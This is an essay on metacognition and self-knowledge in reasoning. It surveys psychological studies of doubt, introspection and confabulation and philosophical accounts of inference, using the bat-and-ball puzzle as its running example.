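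Studies in which people think aloud also give mixed results. Ball and Richardson cite one in which most people who solved the mathematical puzzles gave the right answer from the start. With verbal puzzles, such as what to light first if you have one match, an oil lamp, a newspaper and some wood (the match), most correct answers came after some reflection. Intuition seems to supply the right answer to some problems much more often than to others.

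### Putting numbers on doubt

De Neys gives each intuition a strength between 0 and 1. Uncertainty is then

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|,

where I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of two competing intuitions. Deliberation starts when U rises above a threshold and stops when it falls below it again.

Suppose the threshold is 0.7. Ann's "ten cents" has a strength of 0.9 and her "five cents" only 0.2, so U is 0.3 and she answers immediately. Ben also favors "ten cents", but his strengths are 0.8 and 0.6, so U is 0.8 and he starts to deliberate. He notices that a ten-cent ball would bring the total to $1.20, and "ten cents" weakens. When it reaches 0.6, the two intuitions are equally strong and his doubt peaks, with U at 1. When it reaches 0.2, U is 0.6, which is below the threshold, and he stops deliberating. If a problem brings no intuition to mind, both strengths are zero and U is 1, so the person has to work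 the answer out.

On this model, Ben compares the two strengths automatically, so he can decide when to think slowly without deliberating or thinking about his intuitions.

The formula is a first attempt, and it treats two very weak intuitions the same as two very strong ones. De Neys speculates that multiplying U by both strengths might fix this, so that two intuitions of strength 0.9 would score 0.81 and two of strength 0.1 would score 0.01. But people with no intuitions would then score zero and never start thinking, although they most need to. Some other correction may work better.

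A more serious objection is that the argument may not require logical intuitions. An answer might feel doubtful because it came slowly or because the problem used unfamiliar terms, even if no rival answer had occurred to the person. De Neys's own formula allows for this, since a single weak intuition also produces high uncertainty. The paradox shows that the trigger can't depend on already having the answer that slow thinking would produce, but this doesn't mean fast thinking must contain the right answer. A competing intuition would probably still make the trigger more reliable.

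Ackerman and Morsanyi (2023), in *We know what stops you from thinking forever*, complain that De Neys leaves out well-established findings about confidence and rethinking. The gap is clearest when deliberation doesn't resolve the conflict. De Neys suggests that people may then stop because other tasks become more pressing, but he doesn't explain in detail how this would work. Ackerman's falling threshold is a more developed explanation and has experimental support.

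Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler (2015), in *What makes us think?*, had already proposed a similar three-stage model. A problem prompts several intuitive answers. If the person detects a conflict between them, slow thinking follows, which can either rationalise the first answer or override it.

Pennycook and colleagues give the example of Paul, a well-spoken man with a beautiful home in a posh suburb, who is drawn at random from a group of 995 nurses and 5 doctors, and ask whether he is more likely to be a nurse or a doctor. People who answer "doctor" on problems like this take longer than they do when the numbers and the stereotype agree. They seem to notice the conflict and then spend the extra time weighing the two considerations or defending the stereotype. Pennycook and colleagues conclude from four experiments that people sometimes miss the conflict altogether, and that detecting it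 is separable from overriding the first answer, so an error can come from a failure at either stage. De Neys's model covers degrees of doubt and stopping in more detail, while Pennycook and colleagues' model better explains why someone can think hard and still keep their first answer.

A person can do both the noticing and the overriding while thinking only about Paul, nurses and doctors. The separation between the two therefore need not support the separate-level view, though a defender of that view might think it does.

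### Monitoring without a concept of mind

If monitoring doesn't require thoughts about thoughts, creatures with no concept of belief or knowledge might be capable of it. The philosopher Joëlle Proust thinks they are. In *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (2019), she argues that in this procedural kind of metacognition, unconscious processes pick up cues that experience has linked to success or failure, such as how quickly a memory comes. These processes produce feelings of certainty or doubt, which guide what the creature does next.

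Researchers often test animals by letting them opt out of a difficult trial, sometimes in exchange for a small guaranteed reward. *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* (Shea, Boldt and colleagues, 2014) reports compelling evidence that animals opt out more when a human observer would call them uncertain, for example when they have to remember something for longer. A sceptic can reply that the animals have simply learned to avoid certain stimuli.

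Proust describes a variation on the opt-out test, by Zakrzewski and colleagues (2014), that avoids this objection. Monkeys classified patterns as sparse or dense and collected tokens for correct answers, but lost all their tokens if they made a mistake. Before answering, they could cash in their tokens, which meant an unpleasant delay, but they still had to classify the pattern afterwards. The monkeys cashed in heavily when they were uncertain. Since this didn't let them avoid a hard pattern, they were presumably protecting their tokens from a likely mistake.

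In an experiment by Goupil and Kouider (2016), a researcher hid a toy in one of two boxes while children aged 12 or 18 months watched. A curtain then hid the boxes for a while before the child pointed to one of them. The toy was in a pocket the child couldn't reach, so the researchers could measure how long the child kept searching. Persistence depended on whether the child had chosen correctly, not just on how long the curtain had been closed. In a related study, closer to an opt-out test, 20-month-olds could ask an adult for help, and they did so selectively to avoid choices that were too hard for them.

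Somewhat older children show that this ability can be separate from the ability to talk about one's own mind. Paulus and colleagues (2013) asked children aged about three and a half to remember which object went with which animal, then rate their confidence on a scale of smiley faces. The children's ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they didn't, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they had answered correctly. In another study, three-year-olds skipped trials sensibly, and how well they did this was unrelated to their performance on false-belief tests.

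The philosopher Peter Carruthers offers a first-order explanation of such data. As Proust describes his view, an uncertain animal has a feeling about the world, not about its own perception or memory. This feeling, a bit like curiosity, motivates the animal to investigate or hold back. A monkey might feel bad that it will probably lose its reward, without monitoring how well it saw the pattern. On a similar account, an infant searches for longer simply because it has a stronger memory of where the toy went.

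Proust replies that if memory strength explained the infants' behaviour, persistence should depend only on the delay. She also cites an experiment by Kepecs and Mainen in which rats identified the main odour in a mixture and then waited for a reward. They could stop waiting and start again, and tended to do so on uncertain trials. The same mixture could lead to a right choice on one trial and a wrong one on another, so the rats weren't just responding to the smell.

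These results count against the idea that animals and infants respond only to features of the stimulus. They are weaker evidence against Carruthers's view. An infant's memory can be weaker on some trials than on others even when the delay is the same, perhaps because the infant was distracted as the toy went into the box. A weak memory could then cause both a wrong choice and a short search. The infant's behaviour would depend on an internal state that varies with accuracy, but that state might represent the toy's location and not how well the infant remembers it.

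Carruthers also worries that if this is metacognition, then so is nearly every process that uses feedback, including the control of movement. Proust answers that procedural metacognition involves conscious feelings, which an agent can follow or disregard in activities such as remembering, whereas many other feedback processes run automatically. Her answer depends on animals having such feelings. The evidence that they do includes similarities between their brains and ours. It is suggestive, but less direct than the behavioural evidence.

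The dispute is partly about words, and Proust thinks Carruthers's theory might be very close to hers once he fills in the details. Both accept that a monkey or an infant could behave in these ways without thinking "I don't know".

### Confidence that people can share

If monitoring works without words or concepts, people's ability to report their confidence needs a separate explanation. Shea and colleagues propose that this ability exists so that people can share their confidence with others.

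Shea and colleagues call the basic kind *system 1 metacognition*. When someone sees a line, for example, the average activity of a group of neurons might represent its length. The variation around this average carries information about how reliable the estimate is. If the brain uses that information to weight the estimate, they count this as metacognition. It regulates a single mind, and the person needn't be aware of it.

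But one person's brain has no direct access to the reliability of another's. If two hunters disagree about where a rabbit went, they will do better if each can say how good a view they had. One job of *system 2 metacognition* is to make this kind of information available for report. People also use it to decide what to do about a given level of confidence, and to infer confidence from indirect signs when they have no direct signal. They can use it to control their own thinking too, but Shea and colleagues suggest that this use came later, as a side effect.

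Pairs of people make better joint judgments about what they see when they tell each other how confident they are, which is some evidence that sharing confidence is useful. But it doesn't show that reportable confidence evolved for sharing, and Shea and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence so far is limited.

Their proposal suggests two good tests. In an unfamiliar task that requires cooperation, preventing people from talking about their confidence should harm their performance in a way that preventing them from talking about the task does not. Researchers could also set up an experiment in which an animal that seeks a reward gets one only after low-confidence choices. The animal should struggle with this if confidence triggers reward-seeking automatically, but should be able to adjust if it can learn what its confidence signifies.

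Learning what one's confidence indicates is closer to reflection than acting on it is. Reporting it is no closer to reflection than acting on it, because one hunter can say "I'm fairly sure" and persuade the other to follow without either asking whether the first has good reason to be sure. Cara did ask something like this about her first answer.

None of the experiments above required anyone to do that. People can hesitate, think for longer, change an answer or skip a question because of a feeling they never examine, so doing so doesn't by itself show that they are reasoning about their reasoning. The evidence on monitoring also gives only limited support to the separate-level view, because a distinct mechanism that produces doubt may not be the one that examines it.

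## How a thinker finds out about its own reasoning

A feeling of doubt can alert Cara that something may be wrong with "ten cents", but she can't tell from the feeling what it is. To work out that she had been misled by the way $1.10 splits, she needed information about what had just happened in her mind. There are at least three accounts of where such information comes from.

### Detecting one's own states

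The traditional answer is that people learn about their own reasoning by looking inward. According to inner-sense theories, a mechanism detects a person's mental states much as eyes detect objects. In *How does metacognition work?*, Proust attributes to Descartes an ambitious version of this view, in which thinkers can see both what an idea contains and whether it is clear enough to trust.

The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed a more modest mechanism in 2003. It copies a belief and puts "I believe that" in front of the copy. If Ben believes that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, he then thinks "I believe that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball". He needs no theory of psychology and no evidence from his behaviour, which would explain why people can usually say at once what they think.

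A mechanism like this detects mental states but not their causes. It could give Cara the thought "I'm inclined to say ten cents", but not an explanation of why she is inclined to say it. Nichols and Stich propose that people explain their own states with the same ordinary reasoning they apply to each other.

Even detecting our own mental states is less direct than it seems. Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012), in *Metacognition*, give the example of trying to recall Elton John's real name. You might feel strongly that you know it even though you can't recall it, as if you had detected the name in memory. But Proust cites research by Asher Koriat showing that incorrect fragments can produce a strong feeling of knowing, just as correct ones can. If people were detecting the stored name itself, incorrect fragments shouldn't have this effect, so people are probably estimating from cues. Defenders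 of inner sense can make the narrower claim that we detect only the thoughts we are having now, which is more plausible but leaves out a lot of what Cara wanted to know.

### Interpreting oneself as one interprets others

Carruthers denies that people detect their own judgments and decisions. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) he argues that we learn about them with the mindreading faculty, the capacity we use to work out what other people think. This faculty combines background knowledge with what a person can sense or feel, including inner speech, mental images, emotions and the person's own behaviour, and produces an attribution such as "I think the ball costs ten cents". Proust rejects this as an account of all metacognition, because monkeys and rodents seem to predict their own errors without reading minds.

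Suppose Cara hears herself say inwardly "ten cents, surely". According to Carruthers, she interprets this sentence as expressing a judgment, as she would if Ann said it aloud. She doesn't notice herself interpreting, just as she doesn't when a friend talks to her. She is usually right about what she is thinking because she has much more evidence about herself than about Ann, whose inner speech she can't hear.

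Carruthers gives a matching account of slow thinking in a blog post, *System 2 reasoning (and a word about mindwandering)*. Jane is working on Wason's card puzzle, and her first intuition is to turn over only the A. She is habitually reflective, so she pauses. Memories compete for her attention, and a question emerges in inner speech about what she was taught in a logic course she once took. The question sets off another search of memory, which brings up either an image of a truth table or a rule she rehearsed in class, to look for a case where the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. Either is enough for her to see that she should turn over the A and the 7.

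In this account, only sentences and images are conscious. Jane rehearses one, it calls up another, and unconscious processes carry out the rest of her reasoning. Carruthers sees no need for a further workspace in which beliefs and decisions are conscious. He borrows Stanovich's term "mindware" for the rules and procedures that people have learned, and points out that mindware need not be good. For example, someone from another culture might pause just as Jane did and then follow a learned procedure of consulting a chicken's entrails.

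If Carruthers is right, Cara's question "Why did I say ten cents?" works the same way as Jane's question about her logic course, and Cara then has to interpret whatever comes to mind in response.

Some people say they sometimes have a definite thought without words or images, which is a problem for Carruthers's theory. If they are right, they are aware of a thought with nothing sensory to interpret. Carruthers can reply that these reports are quick interpretations, made so smoothly that they feel like direct awareness. That might be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute with testimony.

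### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) starts from a different observation. If someone asks whether you think it will rain tomorrow, you think about the clouds and the forecast rather than examining yourself. Philosophers call the question about your belief *transparent* to the question about the weather, because you answer the first by answering the second. Boyle builds on the same observation.

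On this account, you start with evidence about rain and reach a conclusion about rain, which you can also express as "I believe it will rain". You don't need to check whether you have the belief, because reaching the conclusion normally *is* coming to believe it. Moran thinks this explains why people speak about their own beliefs with a special authority: they are settling what they believe, and nobody else can do that for them.

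The method works less well for finding out what one already believed. Suppose a friend asks Ann, "Do you think the ball costs ten cents?" She does the algebra and says, "No, I think it costs five." That is what she believes by the time she answers, but a moment earlier she thought it cost ten, and she can't discover that by considering the price of the ball.

Someone who tries to find out what they believe by considering what is true can miss beliefs that don't respond to reasons. Moran describes a patient in psychoanalysis whose behaviour convinces her that she believes someone betrayed her. When she considers whether this person did betray her, she may conclude that they didn't. She knows about her belief only from the outside, as her analyst does. Moran treats this as an abnormal relation to one's own mind, but it might be fairly common. A teacher could sincerely conclude that two groups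 of pupils are equally able and still mark one of them more harshly.

When asked for their reasons, people give the ones they endorse. If someone asks Ben why he thinks the ball costs five cents, he can say "because 2x is ten cents", which is a good reason and also how he got the answer. The people in Wason and Evans's card experiments gave sensible-sounding reasons too, but those reasons apparently had little to do with how they had picked their cards.

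### Stockings, detergent and a drowned child

The best-known evidence that people get their own reasons wrong comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. Posing as consumer researchers, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly. In a version with four different nightgowns, 378 people also tended to favour the garment on the right.

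In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon". Later they had to name things, such as a detergent, where the expected answer was "Tide". Across eight such questions, memorising the relevant pair raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students could remember nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason. They said instead that their mother used Tide, or that they liked the box.

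Some of those students were probably right. If 10% would have said "Tide" anyway, then about half of the people who said it after memorising the pair didn't need the cue. Nisbett and Wilson therefore compared the number of people who reported an influence with the number whom the cue had probably influenced. The ratio ranged from 0 to 244% for different words, so people sometimes overlooked a real influence and sometimes reported one that wasn't there.

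Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Removing the passage made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read it said it added to the impact. Students who read the shortened scene and then saw the missing passage predicted almost exactly the effects that the others reported. Since they could do this without having read the passage as part of the scene, both groups' answers probably came from a shared theory about what moves readers.

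Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their responses by judging what would plausibly cause them. This can give the right answer when the true cause is noticeable and plausible, but an observer could reach that answer in the same way. Carruthers's theory predicts this. An inner-sense theorist like Nichols or Stich can accept it too, since it concerns how people explain their responses.

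The studies have limits, and Nisbett and Wilson list several of them. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Position may have been only one of several causes of a shopper's choice, so a shopper who named another cause may have named a more important one. Some shoppers may have denied that position affected them to avoid looking silly. The researchers also questioned people seconds or minutes after they decided, so the studies don't show how well people could report their reasoning if interrupted in the middle of a decision.

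### Explaining a choice one didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) observed in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that nearly everyone in the field cited Nisbett and Wilson but that no programme of experiments continued their work. In the method Johansson and Hall's team call choice blindness, they change the outcome of a person's choice and ask the person to explain it.

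In the group's first experiment, published in 2005, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. Each person saw fifteen pairs, and on three of them the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People noticed the switch immediately in about 13% of these trials, or about a quarter including those who said afterwards that something had seemed odd. In the other trials, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down, sometimes by pointing to features that the face they had actually chosen didn't have. Johansson and colleagues later compared the wording of these explanations with the wording of explanations for real choices and found very few differences.

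The similarity is the most troubling part, because more detailed or confident explanations of real choices would have suggested that people were drawing on some memory of the decision. But similar wording doesn't prove that both kinds of explanation have the same source, since a person might describe a real memory and an invented one in the same way. Also, few people have much reason to remember a choice between two strangers' faces.

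### Wrong about causes, right about thoughts?

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that introspection should reveal the process of deciding, not the psychological causes of the decision. According to the paper, sceptics misinterpret the stocking experiment because they expect introspection to reveal those causes. They also confuse introspection with working out or remembering afterwards what one's reasons must have been.

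This reply works well for the stockings. Perhaps the last pair felt softer *because* it was last, and the shopper chose it because it felt softer. "It felt softer" would then accurately report what went through her mind, and she just wouldn't know why it felt that way. We don't usually deny that someone knows they have a headache because they are wrong about its cause.

Choice blindness is harder to handle, because the person is wrong about which face they chose, and that isn't a hidden cause. Still, someone who says "I like her smile" while holding the switched photograph may well like the smile now, but they are wrong to think this explains their earlier choice. So the reply seems to protect reports of present thoughts and feelings, but not reports of how one arrived at them.

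Reflection requires knowing both one's present thoughts and their causes. Cara has to know that "ten cents" tempts her, and she also wants to know why. Because that second question is about causes, all the evidence above applies to her diagnosis. Ben would be better placed to explain his answer, because his intermediate steps were conscious and he may have written them down. People probably know their own reasoning best when it was slow and explicit, and worst when an answer just came to them, even though they have most reason to question those answers.

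### Is there a system for reasoning about reasoning?

In *Metacognition and reasoning* (2012), Logan Fletcher and Carruthers apply this picture to what they call meta-reasoning, the monitoring and control of one's own reasoning. They conclude that humans have no dedicated system for it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. If evolution had built a system for monitoring and controlling reasoning, we would expect everyone to have it, and expect it to work fairly well without training.
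2. People are often wrong about why they reasoned as they did, and their explanations resemble the ones they would give of anyone else.
3. Feelings such as doubt do guide reasoning, but they don't require a system that represents the reasoning.
4. When people deliberately improve their reasoning, they use tricks such as making a list, asking what the other side would say, or sleeping on it. They pick these up from experience and from other people, and some people know far more of them than others.
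5. The tricks run on inner speech, working memory and mindreading, which serve many other purposes and presumably evolved for those.
6. So meta-reasoning is probably a collection of learned self-management strategies, which together do some of what a dedicated system would do.

The first step is the weakest, because evolved abilities can be unreliable and vary a lot between people. The fourth has decent support. Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowing Ourselves Together*, collect evidence that people learn from others how to tell metacognitive feelings apart, what the feelings mean and how to express them. People normally think a statement is more likely to be true if it is easy to process, but after experimenters showed them easy false statements and difficult true ones, they began to treat ease as a sign of falsity. Teachers also tell children to reread a multiple-choice question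 if it seems easy and one answer looks obvious, in case it is a trap. A child who had learned this might well do what Cara did with the bat and ball.

These findings show that people can learn to interpret their feelings differently, but not that the whole ability comes from culture. Heyes and colleagues themselves suggest that infants may inherit a core capacity for the automatic kind of metacognition, on which the explicit kind builds.

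Fletcher and Carruthers's conclusion favours the same-process view. If reflection uses the same inner speech and working memory as algebra, plus the concepts that Cara would apply to Ann, then Cara's reasoning differs from Ben's in its topic and in some learned habits that Ben didn't use. Training her would mean teaching her about common mistakes and when to stop and check, rather than strengthening a separate faculty for self-scrutiny.

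But a learned ability can still become a separate system. Heyes and colleagues compare metacognition with reading, which teachers build in each child from mechanisms that evolved for recognising small objects. Although nobody inherits a reading system, a brain injury can destroy a person's reading and leave their speech intact. Practised reflection might similarly become a distinct system, even if Fletcher and Carruthers are right about its origins. The argument from evolution and culture therefore doesn't quite establish the same-process view, which requires that reflection has no machinery of its own in adults.

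More direct evidence would come from people who reason well about the world and other minds but can't assess their own reasoning, especially if other people had the opposite problem. It would also count against Fletcher and Carruthers if people could explain their own inferences much better than an observer with the same evidence, including a record of their inner speech.

Existing brain research provides part of the evidence needed to test Carruthers's theory. Fleming and colleagues report that brain damage can make people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy without harming their performance on the task. This suggests that the brain represents confidence at least partly separately from the information behind the answer. But Fleming and colleagues caution that a separate representation needn't be a metarepresentation. Rating one's confidence is also a much smaller task than explaining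 why one found a conclusion tempting. Researchers would also need to know whether the same patients had become worse at judging other people's minds.

Some psychiatric findings suggest that people use separate abilities to judge different things about themselves. In one study that Fleming and colleagues describe, people with schizophrenia misjudged whether they were in control of a movement task but judged their performance on it normally. Other work found that patients' insight into one aspect of their illness didn't necessarily predict insight into another. These results would be surprising if a single system handled all self-knowledge, but they fit either a loose set of skills or several small dedicated systems.

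### Careful reasoning about a false picture

Another study by Nisbett and Wilson shows how reflection can go wrong. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him act warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him act rigid and distrustful. The second group liked him less, and most of them also found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, although these were essentially the same in both films. They denied that disliking him had affected how they rated his accent, and said that disliking his accent had made them like him less.

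Suppose a student in the second group asks herself whether she is being fair to the teacher. She decides that she dislikes him partly because of his accent, recognises that this is a bad reason, and resolves to think better of him. Her reasoning is careful and each step follows from the last, but she has cause and effect backwards. Her low opinion came from how he treated his students, which was a good reason, and it made his accent irritate her. She ought to discount the irritation instead.

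She is still reflecting, because people can reason about their own reasons and be wrong about them. An inner-sense theorist can say that she correctly detected her dislike and then explained it badly. If her inner sense had misfired and indicated a dislike she didn't have, she would still have been trying to reflect, but on a state that didn't exist. For Carruthers, her case isn't unusual, because all reflection works from an interpretation. On his view, she was reasoning about herself with poor information.

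On Moran's account, when the student asks what caused her dislike, she is studying herself as a psychologist might, which isn't the kind of reflection he considers distinctive of the first person. When she asks whether the man is a bad teacher, she has to think about his teaching, and her false theory about the accent needn't affect her answer. She can answer that question well while still being wrong about how she formed her opinion. Moran would consider it a more serious failure if she concluded that the man was a good teacher, said she now thought so, and went on treating him as a bad one.

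Cara is protected in the same way, because she would have got five cents from the algebra even if she was wrong about why ten cents appealed to her. The mistake would matter more on the next puzzle, where she might watch for numbers that split too neatly and miss whatever had really misled her.

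## Whether drawing an inference already involves self-consciousness

Ben works out that 2x = 0.10 and concludes that the ball costs five cents. His algebra is about prices, not about thinking. But he infers the answer from the equation rather than just having it occur to him afterwards, and it seems natural to say that he sees that it follows. If everyone who draws an inference has to see something like this, then Ben was already aware of his own reasoning in some way, and slow thought is always at least partly reflective.

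### Inferring and merely being caused to think

Boghossian (2016), in *Reasoning and Reflection*, describes a depressive man who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think that there is a lot of suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second, and does so because of its content, but the man hasn't inferred the second from the first.

People often reason from premises that don't support their conclusions. Someone who reasons from facts about chemists, artists and beekeepers to the faulty conclusion that some of the beekeepers are chemists has made an inference, though a bad one. So the depressive man could be reasoning even though his fun is no evidence of suffering. According to Boghossian, he isn't reasoning because he doesn't *take* his enjoyment to support his conclusion.

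Boghossian calls this requirement the taking condition. A thinker infers a conclusion from some premises only if the thinker

1. takes the premises to support the conclusion, and
2. draws the conclusion because of this.

One argument for the condition is that some steps are too big for anyone to make by inference. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, but nobody could infer it directly from them, because seeing the connection takes a long proof. We can still imagine a creature whose brain simply produces the theorem whenever it thinks of the axioms. So inference must have a limit that causation doesn't, and Boghossian suggests that each step has to be small enough for the thinker to take it as valid.

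Another argument appeals to responsibility. We criticise people for jumping to conclusions but not for how their breathing responds to carbon dioxide in the blood, although that is also a response to information. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) argues that we can hold people responsible for an inference only if they perform it, with an aim and some view of how to achieve it. The philosopher Mark Richard disagrees, because he thinks an automatic process can produce a conclusion and people are responsible for whether they keep it, much as a quality controller is responsible for faulty goods that somebody else made. Boghossian replies that this makes people responsible for the conclusion but not for the reasoning, and that checking the conclusion would itself require explicit reasoning. This reply is fair, but it shows only that people must be capable of some explicit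 reasoning, not that every inference resembles it.

Most inferences don't feel like explicit reasoning. Someone who learns that it rained last night concludes that the streets are wet without considering whether the rain supports this. Boghossian answers that people can tacitly take premises to support a conclusion. A person learning to operate a lift follows the instructions consciously at first, and later presses the right buttons while thinking about something else. The person is still following the instructions, and will try to recall them if something goes wrong. Rules of reasoning might work similarly, except that they may have been tacit from the start.

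This exception weakens the comparison, because the lift user once knew the instructions explicitly and can usually recover them. Many people who reason well with "if" and "and" couldn't explain why their conclusions follow. *Inferential transitions* proposes a less demanding account of tacit taking, on which a thinker implicitly takes a conclusion to follow whenever rules built into the mind's architecture guide the step. But if that is enough, Ben could meet the taking condition without being aware of his reasoning at all.

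### Carroll's regress

The taking condition would tell us much more about self-consciousness if taking were a belief about one's premises. But this runs into a problem that Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, published in 1895. The Tortoise accepts two premises:

- **A:** Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- **B:** Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

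Achilles wants him to accept **Z**, that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise says he doesn't yet accept that Z follows, so Achilles asks him to grant a further premise, C₁: if A and B are true, Z is true. The Tortoise grants it, but points out that he now has three premises and hasn't accepted that Z follows from those. Achilles needs another premise, and then another:

Cₙ₊₁ = "if A, B and C₁ to Cₙ are all true, then Z is true".

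Months later, Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps.

Suppose Ben has to believe that his equation supports the answer of five cents before he can infer it. If this belief works as an extra premise, he also has to believe that the equation and the extra premise together support that answer, and so on. He would never reach an answer. Kornblith, who uses a similar regress against some theories of justification, thinks this regress defeats the idea that reasoning requires second-order beliefs.

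Boghossian replies that taking can control an inference without being a premise. A tennis player intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. When it comes to her left, she plays a backhand without inferring that she should. Ben's taking might lead him to his conclusion just as directly. But if Ben arrived at this taking by inference, he would have needed another taking to do so. Boghossian therefore proposes that in basic cases people rely on intuition. It just strikes Ben that if twice the price is ten cents, the price must be five.

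These replies deal with Carroll's version of the problem, but the philosopher Eric Marcus has raised another, which Melis (2026) discusses in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*. If an inference needs support, and an intuition provides it, the intuition seems to need support too. Boghossian could say that intuitions are trustworthy without further support, but then it is less obvious why simple inferences aren't trustworthy without it as well.

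Some philosophers, such as Wright (2012), conclude that we should drop the taking condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, accepts that taking might be coherent but argues that it can't plausibly explain all the knowledge we get by inference. Anyone who drops the condition still has to explain how Ben differs from the depressive man.

### A feeling that the conclusion follows

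In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, Shea proposes that the difference is usually a feeling. Suppose you know that if a card is green at the top, it is red at the bottom. You see that the top is green and conclude that the bottom is red. Now suppose you know that if a card is blue at the top, it is yellow at the bottom. You see that the bottom isn't yellow and conclude that the top isn't blue. Both inferences are valid, but most people find the first smoother. Shea thinks it comes with a stronger *feeling of reliability*.

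This feeling is a form of procedural metacognition, so a thinker can have it without any concept of reliability or inference. It also differs from Thompson's feeling of rightness, which is about an answer. The feeling of reliability is about the step that leads to the answer, so a person could have it strongly while doubting the conclusion. Shea's account of how it works is roughly this:

1. The premises come to mind and trigger a disposition to draw a conclusion.
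2. The same process generates a feeling, which depends partly on how smoothly the step goes.
3. The feeling affects whether the person accepts the conclusion, how confident they are and whether they stop to think again.
4. If steps of that kind lead to contradictions, disappointed expectations or objections from other people, they feel less reliable in future.

This seems to stop the regress. Ben doesn't infer that his step is reliable, since the feeling arises automatically, and he doesn't use the feeling as a premise. Melis argues that this also avoids Marcus's problem, because having a feeling doesn't involve accepting a proposition that would itself need support.

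However, Shea thinks that the feeling does represent something, roughly that *this transition is reliable*, so it can be wrong. He argues that Ben is entitled to rely on it if it tracks reliability well enough, and that Ben doesn't have to check that it does. A critic might ask why reliability alone isn't also enough for simple inferences. Shea replies that steps between conscious thoughts are subject to monitoring, whereas the signal that monitors them needn't be. This is a real difference, but it doesn't fully explain why the two should meet different standards.

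Shea also avoids the regress partly by claiming less than Boghossian. On Shea's account, the feeling influences whether Ben goes through with the inference, but it isn't what disposes him to make it. It also isn't specific to any one inference, so he can't learn from it that *this* conclusion follows from *these* premises. Shea doesn't claim that a step has to feel reliable to count as an inference, and suggests that people sometimes infer things while feeling that the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The evidence is also indirect, because most experiments on reasoning have measured people's confidence in their conclusions, not in the steps.

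If Shea is right, Ben monitors his algebra only in the way a thermostat monitors a room. Reflection might still change what he monitors. Shea suggests that after people judge a pattern of reasoning to be faulty, it feels less reliable the next time. Cara's discovery about "ten cents" could make a similar step feel suspicious in a later puzzle, even if she doesn't question herself again.

### Kant's "I think" and Sartre's cigarettes

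Immanuel Kant and Jean-Paul Sartre thought that self-consciousness was part of thinking itself, not a belief or feeling that accompanies it. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant writes that "it must be possible for the *I think* to accompany all my representations". He means that Ben must be able to think "I think the bat costs a dollar more", not that he constantly does so.

Kant's reason concerns unity. Suppose Ann knows only that the bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and Ben knows only that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Neither can solve the puzzle, because one person has to think both things together. Kant held that thinkers must do this combining themselves, since objects can't do it for them. Brink (2025), in *Nonpositional Consciousness and the Form of Thinking*, interprets him as saying that thinkers are aware of this activity only *in* performing it, not by observing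 themselves combining their thoughts.

The example shows that the same thinker must have both premises, but it takes a further argument to show that the thinker must be aware of combining them. A spreadsheet can combine numbers from two cells, presumably without being aware of doing so.

In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Sartre describes counting the cigarettes in a case. While he counts, he is thinking about the cigarettes and not about himself. But if someone asks what he is doing, he can immediately answer "I am counting". Sartre concludes that he was aware of counting all along. He calls this awareness *pre-reflective* or *non-positional*, because the counting becomes an object of his attention only when he reflects on it. Someone can be aware of counting in this way without being able to explain how they do it, and Sartre mentions that children can add before they can say how.

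Sartre's quick answer isn't conclusive evidence that he was aware of counting before he was asked. Carruthers would say that the question might have prompted him to work out what he was doing from the open case and the number he had just reached. Sartre's defenders can reply that he needed some sense of what he was doing to know to go on from seven to eight. That is plausible, but perhaps he only needed to keep track of the cigarettes and the numbers.

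### What reflection makes explicit

Boyle considered writing a book about Kant's "I think", but turned to Sartre after deciding that the account he had in mind faced problems he couldn't overcome. As Brink explains, Boyle distinguishes *what* a person represents from *how* they represent it. For example, someone can see, imagine or want a cat. People who see a cat show that they are aware of seeing it when, for example, they think of it as "this cat" and look more closely to find out more. They needn't have the thought "I am seeing a cat".

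This gives another answer to the question of whether Ben has to think about his supposing when he considers the back of a card. He might be aware of supposing simply in treating the imagined letter as a supposition and not as a fact. That is close to the suggestion that a supposition differs from a belief only in how the mind uses it. But Boyle would add that the right sort of use is a kind of awareness, which a defender of the simpler suggestion would see no need to claim.

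Boyle's main argument starts from transparency, an observation that Moran also relies on. You can tell whether you believe it will rain by thinking about the clouds, even though clouds are evidence of rain and not of anyone's beliefs. In *Transparency and reflection*, Boyle (2018) explains this by arguing that believing already involves an implicit awareness of believing, which people turn into explicit knowledge when they reflect. On this view, people who have the concept of belief need no extra evidence to say what they believe.

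This explanation is elegant, but Nichols and Stich's copying mechanism would also let people answer without gathering evidence about themselves. Through either implicit awareness or the copying mechanism, Cara could know that she was inclined to say "ten cents", but not why.

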